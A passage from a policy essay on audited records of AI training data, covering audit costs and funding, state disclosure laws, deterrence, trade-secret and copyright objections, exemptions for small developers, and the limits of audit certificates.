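Only the figures for the filter and the slowdown from repeatable training are based on reported or measured results, and both come from much smaller models. Brundage and colleagues describe their audit prices as loose, highly uncertain estimates. The auditors' price may not include a secure room or cluster, for which there seems to be no published figure.

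Delay could cost more than everything else. If each of Llama's 16,384 processors performed 400 trillion operations a second, the run would take about 67 days, and making it repeatable would add between one and five and a half days. Waiting for an audit after training could add much more. A company that expected to earn $5 million a day from a new model would lose $150 million if the audit delayed its release by a month. A trainer can avoid most of this delay by letting auditors work during training.

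A cheaper option would leave out repeatable training, stored checkpoints and replay. The trainer would keep and hash a full record, let the auditor rerun the filter, and pay for an AAL-2 audit. With the same four staff, this would cost a little over $3 million, or about 3% of the cost of the run. It would be good at finding mistakes, but the verifier would have to trust the trainer that no other data went into the run. The other $12 to 22 million would pay for evidence about whether any did, though replay could still miss a single false step.

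In most of these arrangements, the trainer pays. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois bill before it became law. Under that bill, the developer hires the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and the auditor can't have any other financial interest in the developer. An auditor who hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would therefore require payment from another source at AAL-3, and they want a separate body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation. New York already charges large developers a share of its oversight office's costs, and a state could fund auditors in the same way.

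### The case for requiring records

Outsiders currently can't tell an honest exclusion claim from a false one, so a developer that spends months improving its filter gets no more credit than one that only claims to have excluded the content. Audited records would let the careful developer show customers, insurers and governments the difference. Regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who speak up, according to Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, who is quoted in StateScoop.

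Records would also expose mistakes sooner. The flag that switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers for contractors went unnoticed for eleven months. If every document needed a filter score before training, a similar fault in a data pipeline would trigger an error on the first day.

Deterrence is a weaker argument under the current penalties. If the chance of detection is 1%, a $1 million penalty costs a developer that lies $10,000 on average, far less than an honest developer would spend on the audit. For a company with $10 billion in annual sales, a fine of 3% of sales would be $300 million, or $3 million on average at the same chance of detection. Neither average includes the damage to the company's reputation, which could be much larger. A requirement to keep records would deter lying mainly by raising the chance of detection and by ensuring that a company could lie only if its staff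 signed specific false statements.

### The case against, and some replies

The AI company xAI has objected to AB 2013 on trade-secret grounds. An encyclopedia article, *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, counters that OpenAI and Anthropic complied voluntarily, which suggests that a developer can satisfy the law without revealing much. That reply is fair for AB 2013, which requires only a high-level summary, but it doesn't answer the objection to a full provenance record, which would reveal far more.

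An auditor can see the provenance record without publishing it. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, in which small "clean teams" read a rival's confidential files and stay out of related business decisions. They also report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure hardware that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, though so far only on small systems that aren't in commercial use.

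A complete list of sources would help authors and publishers sue for copyright infringement. Developers that fear such lawsuits have a reason to keep poor records, and a mandate for complete records would remove that option. Confidential audits would only partly protect them, because a court might order the developer to hand over the record. Lawmakers could bar the use of audit records in copyright cases, but authors would reasonably object to a rule that hid evidence of copying, and that objection has no easy answer. The risk of lawsuits may explain some of the resistance to detailed disclosure.

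**Small and open developers.** An audit has a minimum cost, however small the model. Open-1B took about 30,000 processor-hours to train, which would cost around $120,000 at $4 an hour. The cheapest AAL-1 audit would cost two and a half times as much. The state laws avoid this problem by exempting small developers, and New York also exempts academic research at its accredited universities. But those exemptions cover most biological models and many open-weight ones.

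Alternatively, the duty could depend on what a developer claims rather than on its size, much as food makers need evidence only if they label a product "gluten-free". A small developer could then release a model without records, as long as it didn't claim to have excluded hazardous content. Developers who publish their whole corpus could meet the duty at almost no cost, because anyone could check it. The drawback is that some developers might stop filtering, or stop saying that they do.

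AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules, because the technology changes faster than such rules can. A statute that named a particular classifier or hash function could soon require an outdated one. Lawmakers could instead require a complete, dated record that an auditor can inspect, and leave the methods to a standards body.

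Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about what it examined and still give false reassurance about the company. An auditor might correctly certify a filtered model while the company runs an unfiltered version internally or sells one to selected customers. The public might also take a certificate to mean that the model is safe, even though fine-tuning can undo the filtering of an open-weight model.

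Clear wording would reduce this danger. A certificate could name the exact weights, the classifier, the share of steps the auditor replayed and the assurance level. Vishwarupe and colleagues would narrow any conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, and a regulator could apply the same rule to model cards.

A true claim that hazardous data was excluded would be worth more if that data were harder to get. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports on a proposal from the research organisation RAND to give legitimate scientists tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse. It notes that restricting public data could slow research. A verifier could also compare the trainer's own record with the system's access logs, which would be an independent list of who had obtained the most dangerous data.
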